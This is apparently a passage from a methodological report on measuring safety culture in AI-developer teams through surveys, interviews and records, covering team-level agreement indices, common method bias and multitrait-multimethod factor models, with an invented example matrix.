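The team is the workable unit because a large developer has many of them, provided that safety culture differs between teams. Evidence from hospitals suggests that it does. *Patient safety culture lives in departments and wards* (Deilkås and Hofoss, 2010) analyzed survey responses from 1,306 clinical staff at one Norwegian hospital. In the safety climate scores, 9.0% of the variation was between wards, 5.2% was between departments, and the rest was between individuals. A review of similar surveys outside hospitals, *application of the Safety Attitudes Questionnaire (SAQ) in primary care*, cites a study of nursing homes in which less than 1% of the variation was between institutions, and another study that found more variation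 between work units than between institutions.

But teams will not differ much on everything. In the Norwegian hospital, 21% of the variation in opinions of the local unit's management was between wards or departments, compared with 7% for opinions of the hospital's top management, which all of them share. If a developer's chief executive sets every launch date, the priority of safety over schedule may hardly vary between teams, and the matrix would show low correlations for that trait even if all three methods worked well.

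Staff at AI companies may also move between projects too often for a project team to have a stable climate. *Joint problem-solving orientation, mutual value recognition, and performance in fluid teamwork environments* dealt with a similar problem by measuring departments, where people worked in different teams from day to day but under the same management. At an AI developer, the equivalent would be the group that reports to one manager over several months.

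Some records exist only for the whole company, such as its incident reports to regulators. If every team were given its company's value, 60 teams from five companies would produce a column of 60 entries with only five independent values. Within any one company the entries would be identical, so no correlation could be calculated. The team matrix should include only records that identify the team, as logs of concerns, test results and corrective actions might. Company-wide records belong in a separate comparison of companies.

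Pooling teams from several companies can also produce a misleading correlation, because all the teams at a company with cheerful staff and tidy records will score high on both. The assessor can remove this effect by subtracting each company's average from its teams' scores. The matrix then tests whether the methods agree on which teams within a company have a stronger safety culture. Such agreement would be encouraging for anyone who wants to compare companies with the same methods, but it would not prove that the comparison works.

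### When does an average describe a team?

Surveys and interviews produce answers from individuals, which the assessor must average to get a score for the team. If the members disagree, the average may describe nobody. The usual check is an index called r_wg, which O'Neill (2017), in *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners*, explains as a comparison between the actual variance of a team's answers and the variance expected if people answered at random:

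r_wg = 1 − (observed variance ÷ variance of random answers)

If every option on the scale is equally likely, the variance of random answers is (A² − 1)/12, where A is the number of options, which gives 2 for a five-point scale. An agreement index of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than random answers would produce.

Two invented teams of eight people both average 3. In the first, six people answer 3, one answers 2 and one answers 4. The variance is 0.29, so r_wg is 0.86. In the second, four people answer 1 and four answer 5. The variance is 4.57 and r_wg is −1.29, which researchers often reset to 0. O'Neill notes that resetting it discards information, because a negative value may indicate subgroups. In the second team, the junior engineers might all be afraid to speak while the senior ones are not, which an assessor of safety culture would want to know.

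*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and reported dispensing errors*, a study of Swedish pharmacies, follows the common convention that r_wg values above 0.70 justify averaging. In *When technology awakens willingness but stalls action*, a study of team safety climate across many firms, the mean r_wg was 0.716, but individual teams ranged from 0.19 to 0.92, and 38.8% were below 0.70. The researchers kept these teams in their main analysis, then repeated it using only teams with high agreement, and the main pattern held. This is better than dropping teams whose members disagree, since in some of them a minority may be frightened.

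The 0.70 convention also becomes easier to meet as a survey gets longer, because the version of r_wg for several questions rises with the number of questions even if people disagree just as much on each one. With a variance of 1.5 on a five-point scale, O'Neill's formulas give 0.25 for one question, 0.63 for five and 0.77 for ten, so the same team could fail with five questions and pass with ten.

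Agreement within teams is not enough, because everyone in the company might give the same answer. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, measures how much teams differ from one another. It is the variance between teams divided by the total variance, so it ranges from 0, when knowing someone's team doesn't help you predict their answer, to 1, when you can predict it exactly. The Norwegian hospital's ICC for safety climate was 0.14, counting both wards and departments. That is within the range of 0.05 to 0.20 that *The role of collective affective commitment*, a study of nurses, cites as typical for this kind of research.

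A team average can be reliable despite a low ICC if enough people answer. The reliability of an average of k answers, called ICC(2), is k × ICC ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ICC). With an ICC of 0.14, eight answers give a reliability of 0.57, just under the minimum of 0.60 recommended in the study of nurses, and sixteen give 0.72. But only 37% of the FAA staff who received the survey gave usable answers, and at that rate a team would need about 43 members to provide sixteen. A matrix for AI developers may therefore have to use groups closer in size to departments than to teams.

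Confidentiality also sets a minimum group size. Worthington and colleagues note that results from fewer than seven people can reveal who said what, and the FAA received only results that combined at least eight people. Their survey gave each person just two randomly chosen questions per trait, which kept it under ten minutes for most people but prevented the researchers from validating it statistically. They strongly recommend asking everyone every question next time. A matrix would also need everyone to answer every question, as well as interviews in every team, and even three interviews per team would mean 150 interviews across 50 teams.

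### An invented matrix

All the numbers in the matrix below are invented. They come from a simple model in which each score combines the trait, the method and random error. A loading is the correlation between a score and one of these components, and its square is the share of the score's variance that the component explains.

| Method | Trait loading | Method loading | Variance from trait | Variance from method | Random error |
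|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.6 | 0.6 | 36% | 36% | 28% |
| Interview | 0.6 | 0.5 | 36% | 25% | 39% |
| Records | 0.5 | 0.3 | 25% | 9% | 66% |

Records have a lower trait loading because the same act can have different motives. They also have more random error because they are often based on few events. For example, a team with four logged concerns can only score 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%.

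The model also assumes that any two of the traits correlate 0.4. The survey and interview methods correlate 0.5, since both depend on what employees are willing to say, and the records are independent of both. To get the correlation between two scores, multiply their trait loadings by the correlation between the traits, multiply their method loadings by the correlation between the methods, and add the two results. (A trait or method correlates 1 with itself.) This gives seven different values:

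- Same trait, survey and interview: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.51
- Same trait, records and either other method: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30
- Different traits, both from the survey: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.50
- Different traits, both from interviews: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.39
- Different traits, both from records: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.19
- Different traits, survey and interview: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.29
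- Different traits, records and either other method: 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12

In the full matrix, trait A is freedom to raise concerns, trait B is priority of safety over schedule and trait C is learning from incidents. Methods 1, 2 and 3 are the survey, the interview and the records. The reliabilities, in parentheses, are the shares of variance not due to random error.

| | A1 | B1 | C1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | A3 | B3 | C3 |
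|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (0.72) | | | | | | | | |
| B1 | 0.50 | (0.72) | | | | | | | |
| C1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | (0.72) | | | | | | |
| A2 | **0.51** | 0.29 | 0.29 | (0.61) | | | | | |
| B2 | 0.29 | **0.51** | 0.29 | 0.39 | (0.61) | | | | |
| C2 | 0.29 | 0.29 | **0.51** | 0.39 | 0.39 | (0.61) | | | |
| A3 | **0.30** | 0.12 | 0.12 | **0.30** | 0.12 | 0.12 | (0.34) | | |
| B3 | 0.12 | **0.30** | 0.12 | 0.12 | **0.30** | 0.12 | 0.19 | (0.34) | |
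| C3 | 0.12 | 0.12 | **0.30** | 0.12 | 0.12 | **0.30** | 0.19 | 0.19 | (0.34) |

### Applying the four criteria

The matrix meets the criterion of convergent validity if it is based on about 44 teams or more. All nine bold values are positive, but with fewer teams 0.30 would not differ significantly from zero.

It also meets the criterion that each validity value should be higher than the heteromethod values in its row and column. Survey and interview scores correlate at 0.51 for the same trait and 0.29 for different traits, a margin of 0.22. Records correlate with either of them at 0.30 for the same trait and 0.12 for different traits, a margin of 0.18. In terms of relative validity, then, records validate the survey almost as well as interviews do, even though their raw correlation with it is much lower.

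The comparison with different traits measured by the same method gives a mixed result. The record measures pass (0.30 against 0.19). The survey measures barely pass against the interviews (0.51 against 0.50) and fail against the records (0.30 against 0.50). A team's survey score for raising concerns therefore predicts its survey score for learning from incidents better than it predicts how the team's concerns were handled. The interview measures also pass against the survey and fail against the records (0.30 against 0.39).

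Correcting the correlations for unreliability shows that the survey and the interview fail for different reasons. The survey still fails against the records, at 0.61 versus 0.70, so its problem is method variance. The interview now passes, at 0.66 versus 0.65, though a difference this small would mean nothing with real data. Its failure in the raw matrix came mainly from noise in the records.

The last criterion is that the traits should relate to one another in the same pattern in every triangle. It can't be tested here because the model gives every pair of traits the same correlation, which leaves no pattern to compare. Correlations between real traits would probably vary. For example, raising concerns may be more closely related to learning from incidents than to the priority of safety over schedule, because a company can't learn from problems that nobody mentions. If so, that pair should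 have the highest correlation in the survey, the interviews and the records.

The contrast trait would help researchers estimate how much of the agreement between surveys and interviews comes from the methods themselves, which the three safety traits can't do alone. Suppose prompt payment of expenses is unrelated to the safety traits and its measures have the same loadings as theirs. Its survey score would still correlate 0.36 with each safety trait's survey score and 0.15 with each safety trait's interview score, but 0 with the records. Since prompt payment is unrelated to the safety traits, the 0.15 can only come from what the survey and interview methods share, and the same 0.15 is part of their agreement of 0.51.

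## How can shared methods and shared sources inflate agreement?

We know from the model behind the invented matrix how much of the agreement between survey and interviews comes from the methods. With real data, nobody knows this amount, so an assessor has to work out how one measure could have influenced the other, or how something else could have influenced both.

Shared methods and shared sources can inflate agreement in different ways, and they call for different precautions. People may answer the same way whatever the question is about, which produces shared method variance. Two measures that the assessor treats as independent may also draw on the same information, which gives them a common source.

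### Habits of answering

*Common Method Bias* (Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues, 2024) lists about two dozen causes of shared method variance. Several come from the respondent, such as a bad mood, a wish to look good, or leniency toward people they like. Loyalty to colleagues or fear of being identified may also affect how staff at an AI developer answer.

Other causes come from the questionnaire itself. Podsakoff and colleagues cite a study in which answers to unrelated questions correlated 0.09 when the questions were adjacent, but only 0.04 when they were six places apart. An effect like this raises the correlations among survey scores, but it can't raise the agreement between a survey and an interview, because the interview doesn't share the survey's layout. Loyalty and fear can raise that agreement, because people bring them into the interview.

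Averaging a team's answers removes part of the problem. If eight people's moods are unrelated, mood adds only an eighth as much variance to the team's average as to one person's score. But averaging doesn't reduce influences the whole team shares. If a company has just fired someone for criticizing a launch, everyone on that person's team may become more guarded, both in the survey and in interviews. The method variance remaining in team scores therefore probably comes mostly from circumstances the team members share.

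### Common sources

A common source can inflate agreement even if everyone answers honestly. At an AI developer, four seem likely:

- The same people take the survey and give the interviews. Someone who misremembers how a manager handled a complaint will report the same mistake twice.
- The interviewer has read the survey results. An ambiguous answer may then get a higher code if it comes from a team that scored well.
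- Staff know about safety work only from leadership messages. An engineer who has never seen a safety test may repeat what the chief executive said about testing, first in the survey and then to the interviewer.
- A news story shapes what staff say, and the assessor also counts it as conduct. A report that a company delayed a release over safety concerns could easily do both.

*What is Method Variance and How Can We Cope With It?*, a panel discussion among psychologists (Brannick, Chan and colleagues, 2010), describes a version of the interviewer's problem in hiring. A supervisor interviews applicants and later rates their work. If he favors people similar to himself, he rates them higher both times, and the interview seems to predict performance better than it does.

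The chief executive, as the common source, may have described the testing correctly. Even so, the survey and the interviews are only as trustworthy as that description, and their agreement adds no evidence for it. Similarly, two newspapers that print the same agency report do not confirm each other.

### How much of a correlation is spurious?

Take two scores, each scaled to have a variance of 1. Each depends on the trait, with a loading of a, and on a shared source that is independent of the trait, with a loading of b. Nothing else in the two scores is related. Their correlation is then:

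r = a₁a₂ + b₁b₂

The first product is the agreement that comes from the trait, and the second is spurious agreement. If all four loadings are 0.5, the correlation is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, and half of it is spurious. Loadings of 0.7 on the trait and 0.1 on the source also give 0.50 (0.49 + 0.01), but almost none of it is spurious. Swapping those two loadings gives 0.50 again, and almost all of it is spurious. An assessor therefore can't tell from the correlation alone how much of the agreement is genuine.

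When two methods are related but not identical, such as reports by two parents on the same child, Charles Lance, a panelist in Brannick and colleagues, multiplies b₁b₂ by the correlation between the methods. In the invented matrix, the same calculation gives a spurious 0.15 of agreement between the survey and the interviews. Without it, their agreement would fall from 0.51 to 0.36. The survey's agreement with the records has no spurious part and would stay at 0.30, so the interviews' apparent advantage over the records would shrink from 0.21 to 0.06.

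A shared source can also hide agreement. Suppose frightened staff complain in an anonymous survey but praise the company to an interviewer who knows their names. Fear then lowers the survey score and raises the interview score, so b₁b₂ is negative. If the loadings are all 0.5 in size, the correlation is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, even though both methods measure the trait.

### What the matrix can't detect

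Relative validity guards against a source that affects every trait, but not against one that affects a single trait.

Adding a source to the invented matrix illustrates the difference. The source has a loading of 0.4 on each survey and interview score it affects, replacing some of that score's random error, so it adds 0.16 to the correlation between any two of those scores. In one version, the source is a general mood that affects answers about all three traits. In the other, it is a memo in which some managers praise people who report concerns, and it affects only answers about freedom to raise concerns. In this example, the memo is unrelated to how safe it actually is to speak up on those managers' teams.

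| Correlation | No added source | General mood | Memo about reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising concerns: survey with interview | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Raising concerns in survey, learning in interview | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Difference between these two | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Raising concerns and learning, both in survey | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.50 |

The mood raises every correlation between survey and interview scores by the same amount, so the difference stays at 0.22. The contrast trait, prompt payment of expenses, would also reveal the mood's effect, because its survey score would correlate 0.31 with the interview scores for the safety traits, up from 0.15.

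The memo also raises the agreement to 0.67, but leaves every correlation between different traits unchanged, so their pattern stays the same. By the four criteria, freedom to raise concerns now looks better measured than before, and the best measured of the three traits. Its validity value exceeds the comparable heteromethod values by 0.38 instead of 0.22, and exceeds the correlations within the survey by 0.17, when previously it barely exceeded them.

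The comparison with heteromethod values protects against shared method variance only when its source also affects the other traits. Marsh and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the comparison ensures that agreement is not simply due to shared method variance.

Records might help reveal a common source. The memo does not change how quickly managers answer logged concerns, so both the survey and the interviews would still correlate 0.30 with the records. If the survey and interviews agree unusually well on one trait, but neither agrees unusually well with the records, the assessor should look for a common source. This evidence is weak because the indicator for that trait may be a poor one, and it disappears if the source also affects the indicator. For example, the EU's code of practice treats an annual reminder about whistleblower protection as a sign of a healthy risk culture.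 If an assessor counted the reminder as conduct and then asked staff whether they knew how to report concerns, part of the agreement between the two measures would come from the reminder itself.

Sources of bias that affect only one trait may be common. Spector (2006) argues in *Method Variance in Organizational Research Truth or Urban Legend?* that bias comes from how a method interacts with the particular thing it measures, not from the method itself. For example, people may shade their answers about whether they fear their manager but have no reason to shade those about their working hours. *A New Perspective on Method Variance* (Spector, Rosen and colleagues, 2019) develops this into an approach that examines the sources affecting each measure separately. Spector uses the argument to suggest that researchers should worry less about method variance in general. But if he is right, low correlations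 between different traits in a matrix are weaker evidence that the agreement on each trait is genuine.

### Raters who had seen the other ratings

Campbell and Fiske's best data have a common source of this kind. The data cover 124 of the first-year clinical psychology students who took part in an assessment. Each student rated himself and three teammates on 22 traits after living with them for six days. After seeing these ratings, three members of the assessment staff agreed on their own rating of each student for each trait.

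For each trait, Campbell and Fiske report how well each pair of methods agreed. Averaged over the 22 traits, the results are as follows:

| Methods | Had one seen the other's ratings? | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and teammates | Yes | 0.43 |
| Staff and self | Yes | 0.25 |
| Teammates and self | No | 0.21 |

The two pairs that could have been contaminated agree more than the pair that Campbell and Fiske call the most independent. They thought the staff were "presumably" little influenced, because the staff had much other evidence about each student. They also attributed the high agreement between staff and teammates to the fact that both groups saw the students from the outside. Both scores also combined three people's judgments, which reduces individual bias and probably makes the scores more reliable. The students tended to rate themselves favorably, which left less variation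 in the self-ratings for other ratings to correlate with.

The averages support Campbell and Fiske on the self-ratings. Staff and teammate scores both combine three outside judgments, and the main difference is that only the staff had seen the students' self-ratings. If the staff had relied heavily on these, their scores should have agreed with the self-ratings much more than the teammates' scores did, but the two averages differ by only 0.04.

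The same comparison isn't available for the teammates' ratings. The staff could reasonably have trusted the opinions of three people who had lived with a student more than the student's own. To find out whether they did, the study would have needed a second group of staff who had not seen the ratings.

Evidence of discriminant validity does not rule out contamination either. Campbell and Fiske used a rough significance test to check whether each trait's validity value was higher than the heteromethod values around it. Of the 22 traits, 21 passed between staff and teammates, 18 between staff and self-ratings, and 17 between teammates and self-ratings. The pair with the highest risk of contamination therefore did best, perhaps because staff and teammates were better judges. But the result would have been the same if staff had copied the teammates' ratings trait by trait, since copying a rating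 of talkativeness mainly raises agreement on talkativeness. Staff and teammate ratings of that trait correlated at 0.82, while neither correlated with the self-ratings above 0.47.

### How serious is the problem?

Psychologists have argued about this for decades, mostly over studies in which researchers ask people about two different things, such as their job satisfaction and their commitment to the company, to learn how closely the two are related.

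Podsakoff and colleagues think the bias is serious and widespread. They took 233 correlations from 59 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier studies) and compared those in which the same person rated both variables with those in which different people did. The same-person correlations were on average 1.6 to 2.5 times as large, depending on whether the variables were desirable or undesirable. For two desirable qualities, which would include two aspects of a good safety culture, the average ratio was 1.65. At that ratio, two safety traits that correlate 0.50 when the same staff rate both would correlate about 0.30 when different people rate them. Baumgartner, Weijters and Pieters, in *The biasing effect of common method variance*, also reject the belief that the bias matters more in theory than in practice.

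Spector calls method variance an urban legend. He argues in the panel discussion that if using a questionnaire were enough to inflate correlations, all variables measured by questionnaire would correlate, but many don't. His earlier paper, *Method Variance as an Artifact in Self-Reported Affect and Perceptions at Work*, reviewed multitrait-multimethod studies, research on people's tendency to give agreeable answers, and comparisons of self-reported absences with records. It found little evidence of bias in the measures he examined. But he accepts that particular pairs of variables can share a bias, even when other variables in the same survey are unrelated.

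Spector and Chan also give reasons to doubt that inflation explains the whole ratio of 1.65. A supervisor or coworker may know less than the person concerned, especially about that person's feelings and perceptions, and ignorance lowers correlations. So when a person's own reports give a higher correlation than someone else's, we can't tell from the ratio whether the first is inflated or the second is too low.

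The two sides differ less on how much method variance there is. Podsakoff and colleagues average seven reviews of multitrait-multimethod matrices and attribute 24% of the variance in scores to methods, 41% to traits and 33% to random error. In one of those seven reviews, Lance and others attribute 18% to methods. But they conclude that this does little harm to observed correlations, because random error lowers them by almost as much as method variance raises them. In the panel discussion, Lance says that in his own work on ratings of life satisfaction, the average correlation between ratings made by the same method was 0.30 before he corrected for both influences and 0.29 after. He adds that the match may be a coincidence, and that nobody knows how common such cases are.

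The invented interviews happen to work this way too. Two of the safety traits truly correlate 0.40, and their interview scores correlate 0.39, so a researcher estimating the traits' relationship from the scores would be nearly right. But only 0.14 of the 0.39 comes from the traits, and the other 0.25 comes from the shared interview method.

This offsetting doesn't help an assessor of safety culture, who wants to use agreement between methods as evidence that the scores reflect the trait. Random error lowers the total agreement between survey and interviews, but 0.15 of that agreement is still spurious and looks the same as agreement that reflects the trait.

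The subject matter also strengthens the concern. Spector says that, as a reviewer, he might still raise respondents' wish to look good as a possible bias when a study covers a sensitive topic. Whether managers punish people who object to a launch is a very sensitive question for employees, so even someone who accepts his general view should be careful with a survey of safety culture.

### Keeping the measures apart

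Preventing the measures from influencing each other is better than checking for that influence afterward. In the most popular statistical check, Harman's single-factor test, bias counts as a problem only if a single factor explains more than half of the variance in all the answers. Podsakoff and colleagues strongly recommend against the test, and Baumgartner and colleagues also consider it unreliable. In the invented matrix, the strongest single factor explains about 37% of the variance, so the test would not indicate a problem, even though the survey method accounts for 36% of the variance in every survey score.

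**The assessor can use separate samples within each team.** This means randomly choosing some members for interviews and sending the survey only to the others. One person's mood or mistakes then can't affect both measures. Podsakoff and colleagues describe studies that split work groups this way, including one that divided each unit into seven subgroups and asked each about a different aspect of the unit's climate.

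Using different people for each method leaves each with a smaller sample. If the intraclass correlation were the same as at the Norwegian hospital, splitting a group of sixteen in half would reduce the reliability of its survey average from 0.72 to 0.57, but setting aside three people for interviews would reduce it only to 0.68. The assessor has to choose the interviewees before sending out the survey, because nobody can remove a particular person's answers from an anonymous survey later.

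Separate samples do not protect against influences that reach the whole team, such as a memo everyone read or the firing of a colleague everyone knew about.

The easiest way to keep interviewers from seeing survey scores is to finish coding the interviews before anyone calculates the scores. If that isn't possible, people who haven't seen the scores can code transcripts with the names of the team and its manager removed. This works less well for a team involved in a famous incident, since the coder may still recognize it.

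Someone who took no part in the survey or the interviews should take the figures from the original logs, following rules the assessor wrote in advance. A team's manager shouldn't choose which records to hand over, because a manager who cares about appearances may influence both what staff tell an interviewer and which files the assessor gets. The assessor should also exclude press reports and company messages to staff from the behavioral indicators.

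Separating the measures in time can reduce inflated agreement, because a respondent's bad day is unlikely to affect both measures if they are taken a month apart. Podsakoff and colleagues cite two studies, including Ostroff, Kinicki and Clark's *Substantive and operational issues of response bias across levels of analysis* (2002), as evidence that a delay of three weeks to a month can noticeably reduce correlations, while a delay of one hour does not.

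On average, though, measuring at different times reduces inflation less than using different people does. In a second set of meta-analyses, correlations between variables measured at the same time were 0.94 to 1.44 times as large as those between variables measured at different times. Loyalty and a habit of generous rating will probably last longer than a month. A long delay also creates a new problem, because the team may change its manager or its habits in the meantime, and that real change would look like disagreement between the methods.

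Timing is more useful when the assessor knows something is about to happen. Spector recommends collecting data before and after a meaningful event, and says two arbitrary dates are not very helpful. If a company is about to announce a new reporting channel, the assessor could run the survey beforehand, so the announcement can't affect those answers.

Survey questions can ask for facts and for how respondents know them. Spector suggests making questions as factual as possible, because factual questions leave less room for interpretation. For instance, different sources agree closely on working hours. A survey could ask whether the team postponed a release in the past six months to finish a safety test, as well as whether its leaders put safety first.

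In both the survey and the interviews, the assessor could also ask whether each answer is based on something the person saw, a colleague's account, or a message from the company. This is the only one of these precautions that directly addresses leadership messages, which reach every team and may circulate for years. If the survey and the interviews still agree when the assessor uses only firsthand answers, company messages are a less likely explanation. If the agreement disappears, that doesn't prove the messages produced it, because team averages based on fewer answers are also less reliable.

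## Which statistical models separate trait from method, and are there enough cases?

Each score mixes trait, method and error, however carefully an assessor keeps the measures apart. The correlations in the invented matrix were calculated from known amounts of each. Confirmatory factor analysis does the reverse and estimates the amounts from the correlations. It has several versions, most of which need more cases than AI developers are likely to provide.

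### The equation behind the models

The basic model treats every score as a sum:

Y = aT + bM + E

- Y is a team's score on one measure, such as its survey score for raising concerns.
- T is the team's real standing on the trait. The same T appears in the survey, interview and record scores for that trait.
- M is the effect of the method on that team, such as a habit of answering favorably. The same M appears in all of the team's survey scores.
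- E is random error, which is different for every score.
- a and b are the score's loadings on the trait and the method.

The analyst can't observe T, M or E, so they decide in advance which trait and method each score depends on, and a program searches for the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations. With three traits and three methods, the program has 45 known numbers (36 correlations and nine variances) and 33 unknowns: 18 loadings, nine error variances, three correlations between traits and three between methods. The 12 extra numbers let the analyst test whether the model fits.

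Schmitt and Stults illustrate the analysis with a study of attitudes toward churches. One measure had a loading of 0.71 on its trait and 0.17 on its method, so about 50% of its variance came from the trait and 3% from the method. The model's predicted correlation between this measure and another measure of the same attitude was 0.66, with 0.65 from the trait and 0.01 from the methods. This was 0.08 higher than the observed correlation of 0.58.

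The analyst can also refit the model with restrictions and check whether the fit gets much worse. If it does when the traits are removed, that is evidence of convergent validity. If it does when all the traits are forced to correlate perfectly, that is evidence of discriminant validity. If it does when the methods are removed, method variance is present.

Using one M for all survey scores requires the strong assumption that a team whose answers are too favorable on one trait is too favorable on the others as well. According to *Do method effects generalize across traits (and what if they don't)?*, most models with a single score per trait and method make this assumption but provide no way to test it. The equation also has no term for a common source that affects only one trait, like the memo about reporting, so the program will probably attribute that source's effect to the trait.

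### Correlated traits and correlated methods

The most general of the usual models lets the traits correlate with one another and the methods correlate with one another. This suits surveys and interviews of the same staff. However, estimation often fails to converge or produces impossible values, such as a negative variance or a correlation above 1.

Marsh and Bailey, in *Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Multitrait-Multimethod Data*, fitted this model to 255 matrices from a study of American schoolboys and to 180 simulated ones. It gave a usable solution for 24% of the real matrices and 22% of the simulated ones. Size made a large difference. Conway, Lievens and colleagues (2004), in *Bias in the correlated uniqueness model for MTMM data*, simulated matrices of several sizes and got these results:

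| Traits × methods | Cases | Usable solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 125 | about 6% |
| 3 × 3 | 500 | about 30% |
| 5 × 3 | 125 | 59% |
| 5 × 3 | 500 | 88% |
| 7 × 4 | 500 | 99% |

A matrix for AI developers with three traits, three methods and 60 teams would have fewer than half the cases of the worst row.

More cases don't always help, because different combinations of trait and method effects can produce the same correlations. *A Multitrait-Multimethod Model with Minimal Assumptions* (Eid, 2000) notes that the model has no unique solution if all the measures that depend on the same factor have equal loadings on it. The invented matrix has a similar problem, since each method has the same loadings for all three traits. The table below shows the values used to build that matrix and another set that fits it equally well.

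| | Original values | Alternative values |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between any two traits | 0.40 | 0 |
| Survey: variance from trait / method | 36% / 36% | 22% / 50% |
| Interview: variance from trait / method | 36% / 25% | 22% / 39% |
| Records: variance from trait / method | 25% / 9% | 15% / 19% |
| Correlation of survey and interview methods | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Correlation of survey and record methods | 0 | 0.39 |
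| Correlation of interview and record methods | 0 | 0.44 |

Both columns give the same 36 correlations and the same reliabilities, so no amount of data could show which is right. In the first, the three safety traits are related and the records are independent of what staff say. In the second, the traits are unrelated and all three methods overlap. Real loadings would vary more, which gives the program some information for choosing between them, but if they vary only slightly, the result will depend largely on chance.

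The contrast trait, prompt payment of expenses, can help distinguish between the original and alternative values. If the trait itself is unrelated to the safety traits and the survey affects its score as strongly as theirs, its survey score should correlate 0.36 with theirs under the original values and 0.50 under the alternative. This is a better reason to include such a trait than any based on the four criteria.

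### Correlated uniquenesses

Another model drops the method factors, so each score is aT + U, where U (the "uniqueness") is everything the trait doesn't explain. The U's of two survey scores can correlate, which allows for method variance within the survey, but the correlation between the U's of a survey score and an interview score is fixed at zero.

This model almost always gives an answer, as it did for 99% of the real matrices and 96% of the simulated ones in Marsh and Bailey's study. But it assumes that the methods are unrelated, so if surveys and interviews share a bias, the model attributes that bias to the trait.

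Marsh and Bailey found that this hardly mattered, since the model overestimated trait loadings by only about 0.02 on average. Conway and colleagues suspected that earlier simulations had understated the bias. It depends on the correlation between the methods multiplied by both method loadings, and no earlier simulation had made all of these large at once. They took realistic values from reviews covering 147 published matrices. When method loadings averaged 0.65 and method correlations 0.50, roughly the top quarter of what the reviews had found, the model overestimated trait loadings by 0.12 on average. With three traits and three methods, it estimated true loadings of 0.40 as between 0.59 and 0.70.

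In the invented matrix, this model would overstate how well the survey and interviews measure the traits and understate how well the records do. If the validity values of 0.51, 0.30 and 0.30 came entirely from the traits, the trait would account for 51% of the variance in survey and interview scores, not 36%, and for 18% of the variance in records, not 25%. An assessor might then drop the records, the only method that doesn't depend on what staff are willing to say.

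The model would fit badly, and that would serve as a warning. The correlations between the survey and interviews imply a correlation of 0.58 between the traits, while those involving records imply 0.40, and the model allows only one value. In the worst condition that Conway and colleagues simulated, fewer than 2% of the usable solutions fit well. An assessor who gets a poor fit from this model should therefore suspect that the methods overlap.

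The choice of model has changed a practical conclusion about assessment centers, where job candidates do several exercises and assessors rate them on qualities such as leadership. Lievens and Conway used the correlated uniqueness model in 2001 and concluded that the ratings reflected the qualities and the exercises about equally. In a later paper with Lance and others, they reanalyzed most of the same data with other models and found that the exercises generally mattered more. An employer could use the ratings to tell candidates about their particular strengths and weaknesses if the first result is right, but only to measure overall performance if the second is.

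### One method as the reference

Eid chooses one method as the reference, which avoids having to separate the trait from all the methods at once. The trait is then defined as what the reference method measures, apart from random error. Every other method's error-free score consists of a part predicted by the reference score and a remainder specific to that method. With three methods, there are two remainders and no method factor for the reference.

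The remainder is what is left after prediction, so it can't correlate with the reference score for the same trait. The model also has a unique solution in cases where the general model doesn't. However, any bias in the reference method becomes part of the trait.

We know the reliabilities in the invented matrix, so we can apply these definitions to it. When the survey is the reference, it predicts 59% of the error-free variance in interview scores and 37% in records. The interviews look much better than the records partly because they share the survey's bias. Half of the survey's own error-free variance comes from its method, and with this model we would count all of it as safety culture.

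When the records are the reference, they predict 37% of the error-free variance in survey scores and 43% in interview scores. The model then measures how far staff reports match conduct, which is closer to what an outsider wants to know. But any flaw in the records becomes part of the trait, so a team that closes tickets quickly without reading them would be scored as one where people can speak freely.

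The survey and interview remainders for the same trait would correlate 0.62. About two-fifths of what they share is the safety trait itself, which the records capture only in part. For example, staff may know about concerns that nobody dared to log. The correlation is therefore not all shared bias, and low agreement with the records does not show that the rest of what staff report is wrong.

Before seeing the results, I would choose the records for a comparison with conduct. But the invented records have a reliability of only 0.34, and the estimates would be unstable unless each trait had several indicators.

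### Testing the criteria without method factors

Marsh and colleagues fit one factor for each combination of trait and method, which corrects for random error but doesn't split scores into trait and method. They then apply the criteria by comparing the average correlations of each type. This requires only an ordinary factor model, which rarely fails to converge.

The data come from eighth-grade students in Australia, Hong Kong, Slovenia and the United States. The five traits include confidence in a subject, interest in it and achievement, and five school subjects serve as the methods. Correlations for the same trait in different subjects averaged 0.43, which was 0.28 higher than for different traits in different subjects. It was only 0.04 higher than for different traits in the same subject, and for mathematics there was no difference.

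This shows that the procedure works on a large dataset, but not that it can validate one method against another. Students reported their confidence in mathematics and physics by answering similar questions on the same questionnaire. Agreement between those answers is much easier to get than agreement between what staff say and what their company does.

For AI developers, the main benefit would be that noise in the records would no longer be mistaken for method variance in the survey. The assessor would need several records per trait, and Marsh and colleagues recommend at least three indicators. For raising concerns, these could be the shares of concerns that were answered within 30 days, answered with a reason, and reviewed by someone outside the team. Marsh and colleagues also suggest more than 200 cases. Any bias that surveys and interviews share would still affect the correlations between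 them, so the assessor would still have to rely on relative validity.

### Staff, teams and companies

An engineer's survey score has three parts: the company's average, the difference between the team's average and the company's, and the difference between the engineer's score and the team's average. A multilevel model estimates these parts together and gives separate correlations for people, teams and companies. *Multilevel CFA MTMM Model for Nested Structurally Different Methods* extends Eid's approach in this way so researchers can study method effects at more than one level.

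A survey and a behavioral indicator can agree across teams within a company but disagree across companies. Suppose that at company X the average survey score for raising concerns is 4.2 out of 5 and teams answer 50% of concerns on time. At company Y the figures are 3.6 and 80%. Within each company, teams that score 0.2 higher on the survey answer 10 percentage points more of their concerns on time. The survey is then a good guide to which teams within a company respond well, but it ranks the two companies in the wrong order. Perhaps staff at X are more loyal, or staff at Y expect more.

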